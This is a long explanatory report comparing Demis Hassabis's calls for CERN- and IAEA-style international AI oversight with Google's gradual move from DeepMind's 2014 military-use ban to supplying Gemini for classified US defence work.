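# Google DeepMind's calls for international AI oversight and Google's move into national-security work

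## DeepMind, Google, and what CERN and the IAEA do

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded the laboratory now called Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Since 2023 he has repeatedly proposed international bodies to oversee artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI with all the cognitive abilities humans have. His models are CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European states run jointly in Geneva, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear facilities around the world. In February 2025 Hassabis co-signed the blog post announcing Google's new AI Principles, which omitted the company's earlier pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In 2026 Google agreed to supply its Gemini models for classified US military work. How far these positions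 conflict depends partly on who makes which decisions at Google and partly on how CERN and the IAEA deal with military work.

### Who decides at Google

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role* recounts, and Google bought the company in 2014. For nine years it worked alongside Google Brain, a separate AI research team inside Google. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged the two in April 2023. According to The Verge's *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*, Hassabis took charge of the combined group, Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, until then Google's head of AI, became chief scientist. The merger moved Hassabis from running a research subsidiary to running the laboratory that makes Google's main commercial models.

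Google belongs to a holding company, Alphabet, and Pichai is chief executive of both. He has changed the laboratory's place in the company more than once. In *Building for our AI future*, an April 2024 note to staff, he announced changes to model research and the responsible-AI teams, among others. Google Cloud, a different part of the business, sells computing power and access to Gemini to companies and governments, so a defence ministry that wants a Google model deals with Google Cloud rather than with the researchers who built the model.

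Hassabis's title overstated his control in one respect. He led the laboratory, but Pichai outranked him and another division had the government customers. When Hassabis calls for an international body in an interview or an essay, he does not commit Alphabet to anything, but a set of principles on Google's official blog is company policy. His signature on the February 2025 post ties him to that policy more closely than his job alone would.

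Hassabis also became less involved in daily operations over time. On 5 August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu does not have the title of chief executive. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, that the move had been at least a year in the making and that he had been passing responsibility for Gemini to Kavukcuoglu. These sources are anonymous, but Hassabis's note to staff supports their account. In Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he wrote that the Gemini models were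 in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". Outsiders can hold him to the February 2025 post without much qualification, but his personal share in the decision on the military agreements of the following eighteen months is harder to establish.

### CERN

In February 1952 a group of European governments set up a council to plan a joint nuclear research laboratory, and CERN takes its name from the council's French initials. In 1953 the governments signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* in Paris. According to the record that the Dutch government publishes, twelve states took part in the conference that approved the text, including Britain, France, West Germany and Yugoslavia. The United States and the Soviet Union did not take part. The convention came into force in September 1954.

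Every three years the CERN Council sets each member state's share of contributions based on its average net national income over the three latest years with available statistics. The Council can cap any one state's contribution to a programme by a two-thirds majority, and a state that joins late pays an extra sum towards equipment the others have already bought. Each member has one vote in the Council regardless of how much it pays. CERN staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government. Contributions have funded particle accelerators, including a proton synchrotron at Geneva of more than ten gigaelectronvolts, and the exchange and training of scientists.

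The most important sentence for AI in CERN's convention is in Article II. In it, members agreed that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and that it would publish its experimental and theoretical results or make them generally available. Members amended the convention in 1971, but this wording is original and appears in the earlier treaty-series text from the British foreign ministry, the FCDO (1960). Rolf Heuer, a former director-general, made remarks that CERN published around its sixtieth anniversary, in which he credited the commitments to fundamental research and open publication with securing peaceful collaboration among scientists from all countries.

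Article II of CERN's convention restricts the organisation but not its member states. Britain had tested an atomic bomb the year before it signed, and nothing in the convention required it to stop building more. Article III requires members to help scientists and technical information move between them, but it lets a state withhold anything whose disclosure it considers contrary to its security interests. CERN has no inspectors. Its Council can expel a member that fails to meet its obligations under the convention, but those obligations do not cover work in the member's own weapons laboratories.

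The founders gave up little by accepting the military clause, because Article II also confines CERN to high-energy particles, cosmic rays and closely related research. States that wanted weapons could pursue them elsewhere and lose nothing by publishing CERN's results. A CERN-style body for AI, in which states would pool money and researchers to build advanced systems, would not have that separation, because an army can use a model that writes software or analyses images as it stands. Article II's requirements to avoid military work and publish results, which are compatible in particle physics, would therefore conflict in AI. If the body published its models, armed forces could take them; if it kept them secret to prevent this, it would give up the openness that Heuer thought had made collaboration possible.

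### The IAEA

The IAEA was first proposed as a store of nuclear material for peaceful use, not as an inspectorate. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), delivered on 8 December, US President Dwight Eisenhower asked the governments "principally involved" to give part of their uranium and fissionable material to a new agency under the United Nations. The agency would store the material securely and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. Eisenhower said a merit of the plan was that it could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of trying to set up worldwide inspection. He hoped the contributions would begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles.

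He did not offer to stop making weapons in the meantime. In the same speech he told the General Assembly that the American stockpile "increases daily", that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions since 1945, and that all four of its armed services could use atomic weapons. He added that the Soviet Union had put extensive resources into its own programme and had exploded at least one device involving thermonuclear reactions. Both arsenals were growing when the Statute of the IAEA (1956) came into force on 29 July 1957, and they kept growing for years. The Soviet Union and the United States still joined the agency, whose founders had not made ending the arms race a condition of starting it.

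Article II of the IAEA's Statute requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses the help it provides "to further any military purpose". The Statute by itself applies safeguards, the agency's term for its checks, only to projects the agency assists and to activities for which a state, or the parties to an arrangement, request them. Where safeguards apply, Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" and to any person whose work involves the safeguarded items.

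The general obligation to accept safeguards came later, with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Liou's *Legally bound* explains that every party without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements have a narrower purpose than the Statute's language suggests. Inspectors verify that nuclear material does not go into nuclear weapons or other explosive devices, which leaves room for other military uses such as submarine propulsion.

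Under such an agreement, the government first reports all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, keeps a national system of accounts, and gives the agency the designs of its facilities. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens the accounting that follows to a bank audit. An inspector compares a plant's books with the state's reports, then checks that the material is there by counting and weighing items, measuring them with radiation detectors, and sending small samples for laboratory analysis.

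Inspectors leave seals and cameras in place to monitor nuclear material between visits. The agency calls this preserving "continuity of knowledge". If the seal on a container is intact, the inspector need not measure its contents again. Inspectors also compare the building with its declared design and take environmental samples, since traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium can reveal work that the state never reported. An additional protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, allows short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site. States may decline the protocol, and by the IAEA's count, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025 had not yet brought one into force. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards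 symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Each yearly cycle ends with a formal conclusion about whether the state has kept its obligations, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*. Inspectors report any breach to the director general, who passes it to the 35-state Board of Governors. Under Article XII, the board must call on the state to remedy the breach and must report it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The agency itself can only cut off assistance, ask for the return of material it supplied, and suspend the state's membership rights. Anything stronger is up to the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have a veto.

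Iran's case is the most recent test of that last step. The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, as the IAEA (2026) recalled in a later resolution. The board must report such a finding, but it delayed doing so to give Iran more time. The UK government (2026) described this to fellow board members as deferring a statutory obligation. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the finding, the United States soon followed, and Iran has since refused inspectors access to the damaged facilities. The board voted to refer the matter on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding. Murphy (2026) noted that this was its first such report on Iran in twenty years.

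The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia and China opposed. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), their opposition makes action by the council unlikely. After the 2006 referral, the council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not. The inspectors followed much the same procedure both times, but the great powers agreed only in 2006. An IAEA-style body for AI would probably also depend on agreement among the great powers, however good its technical methods were.

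### The exempt states

The five states with vetoes are also the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and the treaty does not oblige them to accept safeguards. Instead, each has voluntarily offered a list of facilities, from which the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The American offer is broad but excludes facilities whose activities have "direct national security significance", according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Britain may withdraw sites or material on national-security grounds. The offers were meant to address fears among states without nuclear weapons that inspection would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, according to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page by the British regulator, ONR. The IAEA's conclusion for 2024 about these five countries covered only material in "selected facilities". India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the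 treaty, and their safeguards agreements cover only specified items.

These exemptions matter for any AI agency modelled on the IAEA because the United States and China, which both have them, are home to most of the leading developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). An AI inspectorate with the same exemptions would have the fullest access in countries that build few such models, and could inspect work in the United States and China only where they allowed it. If the inspectorate had no exemptions, both countries would have to accept inspection on terms that neither has ever granted the IAEA.

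### Two ways of separating civil from military work

CERN and the IAEA both separate civil work from military work, but in different ways. Governments keep military projects out of CERN's laboratory and remain free to pursue them elsewhere. IAEA inspectors track nuclear material through a country's civilian industry to make sure that none of it ends up in a bomb. Neither arrangement obliges every participant to give up weapons work. If a shared AI laboratory followed CERN's precedent, a company that sells AI to an army could still contribute to it, provided that the laboratory itself did no military work. If an AI inspectorate had the IAEA's exemptions, it could inspect the company's civilian models but probably not its classified work for the US government.

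Both arrangements also depend on telling civil work from military work, which is harder with AI. An auditor can notice when uranium diverted to a warhead is missing from a power station's inventory, but copying a model leaves nothing missing. Pichai said in August 2026 that more than 950 million people used the Gemini app each month, and Google has agreed to supply models from the same family for classified work. Because the civil and military models can be identical, a rule separating the two uses would have to govern what customers may do with a model, through contract terms and control over access.

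## Limits on military use that DeepMind and Google accepted, 2014 to 2024

When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, they obtained a ban on military use of its technology. Google's first public policy on military use, adopted in 2018, was narrower. DeepMind signed a public pledge against autonomous weapons that summer. By 2024, however, Google Cloud was selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces, which the 2018 policy did not prohibit.

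### The 2014 sale terms and the ethics board

The sale agreement is not public, so its terms are known from descriptions. Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over a later military agreement, quotes Hassabis in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* as saying that "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would be "used for military or intelligence purposes". In 2024 TIME described a promise that the technology would not be used for military or surveillance purposes. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) put it to Hassabis that Google had signed a contract ruling out use for military or weapons purposes. Hassabis answered without disputing that the contract existed.

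The three versions would have had different effects outside military use. A ban on intelligence use would stop a spy agency from using DeepMind's software to sort intercepted messages, and a ban on surveillance might also cover police forces. All three accounts agree that the term banned military use, and none mentions an exception for harmless work. If they are right, the ban depended on who the customer was, so an army could not have used a DeepMind system even to schedule hospital appointments. Neither DeepMind nor Google accepted so broad a limit again.

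DeepMind's founders also tried to keep control of their most important technology. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, describes the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract the two companies signed in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London drafted it. According to one person familiar with the transaction, it gave a panel called the Ethics Board control over DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it. The same person said the board gave DeepMind solid legal backing against Google. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and Hodson's account of its contents rests largely on that one anonymous source.

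Even on this account, the Ethics Board had little to do with ordinary sales. Its authority covered AGI, which did not exist, and a program that picks out vehicles in aerial photographs is far from AGI. For such technology, the founders had only the separate promise about military use.

In *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hassabis described an internal ethics board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople and expected to disclose their names "shortly". He was also trying to convene a similar external board that several computing companies would share. Three years later, Hodson found that the internal board's members were still secret, though a source close to both companies said that they included all three DeepMind founders. TIME later reported that DeepMind's leaders had hoped an independent ethics board would govern uses of their technology, but that it met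 only once before Google's AI Principles replaced it. Hodson and TIME may have been describing different boards, since one that included all three founders would not be very independent. Neither reported a case in which a board blocked a sale.

The 2014 terms would have been awkward to enforce because DeepMind, which had the clearest interest in the military ban, was now a subsidiary of Google, the company that had agreed to it. Hodson thought Hassabis had other kinds of leverage. Many researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, which would rather employ them through DeepMind than lose them to Facebook or Apple. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who then ran Alphabet, was also sympathetic. These protections depended on particular people staying in their jobs, and Pichai replaced Page as head of Alphabet in December 2019.

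### Project Maven

Google's first public limits followed a protest by its staff. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Pichai to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the next month. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reports more than 4,000 signatures.

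Google gave way around the beginning of June 2018, when it said it would not renew the Maven contract. A week later, on 7 June, Pichai published the AI Principles, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the American privacy group EPIC, describes the Principles as a direct response to the outcry over Maven.

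The employees' petition asked for something narrower than a general policy. It called for Google to cancel the Maven partnership, but management let the contract run to its end and declined to renew it. Google could still sign a similar contract later, unless the new Principles ruled it out.

### The 2018 exclusions

Pichai's post set out seven objectives for AI, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. Under a separate heading, "AI applications we will not pursue", Google undertook not to "design or deploy" AI of four kinds:

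- technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm", although where there was a material risk of harm Google could still proceed if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks";
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- tools for collecting or using information in surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms";
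- anything built for a purpose contrary to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The scope of the ban depends heavily on the word "principal". Google plainly ruled out building a missile guidance system, but it did not clearly rule out selling an army a general-purpose language model, because such a model is not mainly for injuring people, even if some officers use it to plan attacks. The words "or implementation" could cover a general tool that somebody has built into a weapon, but a customer may do that long after the sale.

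Maven is hard to classify under this wording. Software that labels people and vehicles in drone footage does not itself injure anyone, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on what the analysts do with the labels. Pichai did not mention Maven in the post or explain how the rule would have applied to it. Within a week, Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, raised a wider problem in a comment that appears in the university's *Google CEO* (2018). She noted that even armed forces may repurpose AI that a company developed for something else, and asked what responsibility the developer keeps after releasing its products.

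Google addressed that problem with a list of factors for judging likely uses. Reviewers were to consider how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful use, whether it was unique or generally available, and how large its impact would be. They also had to consider whether Google was supplying general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or building something custom. Pichai gave no weights for these factors. On the last factor, at least, the test was more lenient toward standard products than toward projects like Maven, because Google is less involved when an army rents standard cloud software than when it commissions its own system.

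The surveillance rule left even more to judgement. Google named no treaty, court or United Nations standard to settle which norms were internationally accepted. Governments disagree about how much surveillance is tolerable, and many conduct it on a large scale, so a rule based on accepted practice forbids less as a practice spreads. The rule also did not ban all surveillance, so a police force or an intelligence service could be a customer as long as Google judged its methods to be within the norms.

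Pichai wrote that Google was "not developing AI for use in weapons" but would continue to work with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, healthcare for veterans, and search and rescue. He said the company would actively look for more of this work. The 2014 terms, as Hassabis described them, barred the use of DeepMind's technology in any such military work.

Nobody outside Google could enforce the exclusions. Pichai called the Principles "concrete standards" that would govern research, product development and business decisions, but his post provided for no outside reviewer and no penalty. Google alone interpreted the rules and could rewrite them. Google's *AI Principles*, as they stood in May 2024, still contained all four exclusions and ended with a notice that "this list may evolve". In practice, the main check was the risk that employees would protest or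 leave, which had also led Google to adopt the Principles.

### The pledge against lethal autonomous weapons

Six weeks after Google published its Principles, DeepMind signed the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) in its own name. The pledge came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Its president, Max Tegmark, announced the pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. Signatories agreed that nobody should ever let a machine decide whether to take a human life, and promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons.

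By then more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, names Google DeepMind, but no other part of Google, among the organisations, and Hassabis among the individuals. DeepMind's other two founders, Legg and Suleyman, also signed, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*. Australian Defence Magazine lists Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, among the individual signatories.

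Google's 2018 exclusions ruled out only designing or deploying AI for certain uses, whereas DeepMind's pledge also rules out supporting other people's work on the weapons it covers. But the pledge is much narrower, covering only one type of weapon, which Conn defines as a system that can identify, target and kill a person when no human makes the final decision. That leaves out the drones of the time, which people controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory could have worked on Maven, or supplied software that recommends targets, and kept the pledge as long as a person authorised each attack.

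The pledge has no enforcement clause, monitoring or withdrawal procedure, so a signatory who breaks it risks only embarrassment. Signatories presented it partly as a stopgap. They called on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against lethal autonomous weapons, and held themselves to a higher standard because such laws did not yet exist. By April 2018, 26 countries, including China, had announced support for some kind of ban. By signing, Hassabis both asked for international rules and accepted a limit on his own company. A dispute arose in 2026 over whether Google's later military contracts are consistent with his signature.

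### The JEDI cloud competition

The first visible test of Google's AI Principles came in October 2018, when the company withdrew from the competition for the Pentagon's Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract shortly before bids were due. The Pentagon planned to award the cloud-computing contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, to a single supplier. A Google spokesperson said the company could not be sure that the work would fit the Principles, and that parts of the contract required government security certifications it did not have.

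Google was unlikely to win JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract, without the necessary certifications, so it is hard to tell how much business it lost because of the Principles. Google also said it would have bid for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers, so it evidently did not think the Principles ruled out military cloud services as a whole. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 after a long legal fight between Amazon and Microsoft. The Principles still contained the same exclusions in December 2022, when the Pentagon named Google as one of four suppliers that could compete for work under the replacement, which was worth up to $9 billion.

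### DeepMind's loss of independence

DeepMind's own safeguards were weakening over the same years, and its health division was an early example. In 2016 Suleyman, who led the division, wrote that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced that the division would become part of its new health business, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind told Hodson that no contracts had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent. It had therefore not simply abandoned its promise, but Google clearly controlled the people who had made it.

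The health division also had an outside review panel, the closest thing to a working Ethics Board that anyone has described in detail. Mike Bracken, one of its members, resigned in December 2017 because he thought it was more window-dressing than oversight, according to several people who knew of his resignation. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, the panel's chair, defended it by saying that members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. Neither man claimed that the panel could overrule DeepMind or Google.

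DeepMind's managers meanwhile negotiated with Google for a legal structure that would give them more independence. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal form that non-profit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. From then on, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work, although the founders had designed the original Ethics Board to keep their most powerful technology out of Google's sole control.

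Turner quotes Hassabis as telling his biographer that he had first wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning without relying on anyone's goodwill, and later worked on building trust and having a seat at the table. The 2014 contract was an example of the first approach. After 2021 DeepMind could rely on little except the second, and the 2023 merger with Google Brain drew it further into Google.

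### Project Nimbus and sales through Google Cloud

In 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon to supply cloud services to its government under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. Google told TIME that Israeli ministries use its ordinary commercial cloud and that the work was not "directed at" highly sensitive or classified tasks, or at military ones "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". But TIME had revealed in April 2024 a direct contract under Nimbus to supply cloud computing and AI services to Israel's defence ministry.

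Those two accounts can both be true. A defence ministry has administrative work, such as payroll and supply, and Google's statement describes the contract's intended use, which does not establish how the ministry actually uses the service. TIME also cited reports that the Israeli military used AI for mass surveillance and to select bombing targets in Gaza, but it did not report that those systems ran on Google's products. The available evidence therefore shows that Google sold AI services to a military at war, but does not show that it broke the 2018 exclusions.

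DeepMind built the technology, and Google Cloud supplied it to military customers bundled with its other software. Those customers accepted Google's terms of service and an acceptable use policy, which forbids using the products for "violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury". One DeepMind employee told TIME that whether to take on military work "isn't really our decision any more".

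To apply the limit in the 2014 sale agreement, Google only had to know that a customer was an army. Under the 2018 exclusions it had to judge what a product was mainly for, and under the acceptable use policy it had to know what the customer was doing with it. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company sees little of how governments use its infrastructure, and that this might make checking for violations difficult or even impossible.

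### The 2024 staff letter

In a letter dated 16 May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory's staff, asked its leaders to drop Google's military contracts. They said the letter was not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict, though they linked to TIME's report on the Israeli defence ministry. They also asked the leaders to investigate claims that armed forces and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and create a new body to prevent future military use.

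The signatories argued that any involvement with the military or weapons manufacturers went against DeepMind's mission statement and Google's AI Principles. Their appeal to the Principles was weaker than it sounds, because Pichai had said when he announced them that military work would continue. The 2014 terms would have supported their argument much better. In effect, they were asking Google to restore the 2014 ban and set up a board to enforce it.

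Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, replied at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers were legally bound by its terms of service and acceptable use policy. The employees had written because they thought these existing rules were inadequate. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the requests, according to four people with knowledge of the matter.

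The Maven petition had won a concession in about two months. The two protests are not directly comparable, because the petition drew signatures from across Google and had about twenty times as many. Their targets also differed. Google could let a single drone-imagery contract lapse without changing the rest of its business, but cutting off every military user would have meant refusing a whole class of Google Cloud customers.

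The table gives the position at the end of 2024, about five weeks before Google removed the exclusions.

| Promise or decision | Who could change it | Status at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on military and intelligence use of DeepMind technology, in the 2014 sale terms | Google and DeepMind by agreement; in practice Google, which owned DeepMind | No longer observed: Google Cloud sold DeepMind technology to armed forces |
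| Ethics Board with control over DeepMind's AGI technology, in a contract from the year before the sale | Google and DeepMind by agreement | No sign of activity; TIME reported that DeepMind's independent ethics board met once and that the AI Principles replaced it |
| Decision not to renew the Project Maven contract, June 2018 | Google's management | Carried out, but it covered only that contract |
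| The 2018 exclusions in Google's AI Principles | Google alone | Still in force, with military sales outside the excluded areas allowed |
| Pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, July 2018 | Each signatory, since the pledge has no enforcement clause | Still standing for DeepMind and Hassabis |
| Withdrawal from the JEDI competition, October 2018 | Google's management | Overtaken: Google became a supplier under JEDI's replacement in 2022 |
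| Ban on violent uses in Google Cloud's acceptable use policy | Google alone | In force, though Google could see little of what government customers did |

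## Hassabis's proposals for international bodies, 2023 to early 2025

While Google Cloud was selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces, Hassabis was asking governments to oversee AI together. His proposals grew more ambitious. In 2023 he wanted to begin with a scientific panel that would write reports, and by early 2025 he was describing a joint AGI laboratory, an inspectorate and a political body of many countries. He made these proposals in interviews, usually in a few sentences, and left most of the design open.

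### From a climate panel to a "technical UN"

In May 2023 Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, said the world should treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. They did not name an institution or ask any government or company to take specific action.

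Hassabis was more specific that October, shortly before Britain's AI safety summit. DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) quotes him saying that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and that "we can't afford the same delay with AI". According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he told The Guardian that he wanted to start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments, followed by a CERN for AI safety and perhaps eventually an equivalent of the IAEA.

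Each step would require more of governments than the one before. The IPCC issues no rules and inspects nobody, so states can join it without giving much up. They would have to fund a body like CERN and admit inspectors from one like the IAEA. According to IBTimes UK, Hassabis's co-founder Suleyman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had also recently called for a body like the IPCC, and OpenAI's leaders had suggested an agency like the IAEA earlier that year.

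He returned to the subject on Google DeepMind's podcast, apparently in 2024. According to a listener's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, titled *demis hassabis google deepmind the podcast*, he still thought a "CERN for AI" was the best path for the final few years of the AGI project. He had earlier described only a place to study safety, but now he wanted countries to cooperate on building AGI with architectures that they knew to be safe.

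Early in 2025, Hassabis described a three-part arrangement. Researchers from many countries would collaborate in a CERN for AGI, a body like the IAEA would monitor unsafe projects, and a supervising body of many countries would act as a kind of "technical UN". In late April, Ibon (2025) still presented the first two parts as Hassabis's solution in *AGI by 2035?*, but did not say where Hassabis had proposed them.

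The date of the proposal matters because Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. Hassabis most likely described the three parts on stage in Paris with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Gee (2026), in *Letters #314/315*, published a transcript of the two men's next joint appearance, in which the moderator recalls that the earlier one was in Paris the year before. A photograph in Geo News' *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025) shows Hassabis at the AI Action Summit there on 10 February. If the conversation took place around the summit, he made the proposal about a week after Google dropped the pledge.

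That date is inferred, but on 14 February Axios (2025) published another interview from the same week. Speaking at the summit, Hassabis said of rules for AI that "it has to be international". So he was still calling for international oversight after the change of policy, regardless of when he first described the three bodies.

The biggest change since 2023 was in the purpose of the proposed CERN, which shifted from AI safety to AGI. A CERN for AI safety would study systems that companies build, and governments could fund one without interfering in the commercial race. A CERN for AGI would instead help build the most powerful system of all. Unless companies slowed down or joined it, it would compete with them and might speed up the race.

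### Four institutions in a DeepMind paper

Policy researchers at Hassabis's laboratory had already studied most of these ideas. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) examined four possible bodies and the difficulties of each. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind. The others included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI. Hassabis is not among the authors or the people they thank, so the paper is better evidence of his policy staff's views than of his own plans.

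Ho and colleagues identify the work that needs doing before asking who should do it. The research tasks are studying safety, building expert consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. On the regulatory side, international bodies could set safety standards, help countries apply them, monitor compliance, and control inputs such as chips and data. In 2023 the OECD and the G7 were working on consensus, and standards organisations had begun developing norms. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Ho and colleagues found little international oversight or certification.

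The first institution Ho and colleagues discuss is a Commission on Frontier AI, a counterpart of the IPCC. They think its aim is worthwhile in most circumstances but doubt that it could work as well as the IPCC. The IPCC's most recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, but no comparable body of research existed on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might also press their own interests on the experts. Global membership would give the commission more legitimacy but might make meaningful consensus harder to reach. Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller, less official panels might keep up better with the technology.

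An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and possibly check that they comply. States might report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or the organisation might review each country's regulations, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. In the most intrusive option, inspectors would search for large data centres and visit them, which the paper compares in part to IAEA safeguards. According to the paper, agreement would probably become harder to reach as the checks become more intrusive.

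This organisation would also have trouble deciding what to regulate. International standards take a long time to write, and Ho and colleagues point out that models that were at the frontier a year ago are already outdated and widely available. States would need a reason to join, too. One precedent is aviation, where governments close their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification. They could likewise refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, or reserve computing power and advanced models for participating countries.

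The third proposal, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or build advanced AI and share it. Precedents include Gavi, the partnership that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries, and the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel. The Collaborative could help countries that commercial developers serve badly, although access alone would do little for a country without the infrastructure and trained people to use it. More speculatively, the paper suggests that a neutral coalition with strong AI of its own would make it less dangerous for any state to fall behind in a race. It also acknowledges that sharing powerful general-purpose AI spreads its dangers.

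The last is the AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN and the international fusion experiment ITER. It would have large computing resources, obtain models by agreement with the leading companies, and recruit top researchers to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. But safety researchers may do their best work beside the people who build the systems, and moving them could leave the companies with less in-house expertise. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts at both the project and a company.

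Hassabis's October 2023 list corresponds to the Commission, the Safety Project and the Governance Organization, in that order. He may have been drawing on the paper, although such comparisons were common that year. His 2025 proposal is further from the paper. A CERN for AGI would develop frontier AI, a task the authors give to the Collaborative. They answer "maybe" to whether developing frontier AI collectively would make the technology safer, and give the same answer for joint safety research. None of their four bodies has the general supervisory role of a "technical UN".

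### Membership and China

Hassabis's main argument for international rules applies to China as much as to any other country. He said on the podcast that an AI system deployed in China would not stay there, and he told Axios that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them. An inspectorate without China would miss a large part of what it was meant to monitor.

Members of the joint laboratory, by contrast, would presumably get the technology. In April 2025 Hassabis told Perrigo that society had to find a way to give good actors access to AI while restricting it for bad ones, up to and including "rogue nations". He did not say which nations he meant. Each body could have different members, so a Western government might want China under inspection but outside the laboratory. China would have little reason to agree, because it would be opening its data centres to inspectors while its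 rivals built AGI without it.

Ho and colleagues would offer countries access to advanced AI in return for accepting the rules. That might work for a country with no frontier laboratories. For China, it conflicts with US policy, since the United States was already using export controls to keep some AI chips from Chinese buyers. Ho and colleagues are more hopeful about a narrower bargain, because they think the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems, though they expect adequate monitoring between geopolitical rivals to be very difficult.

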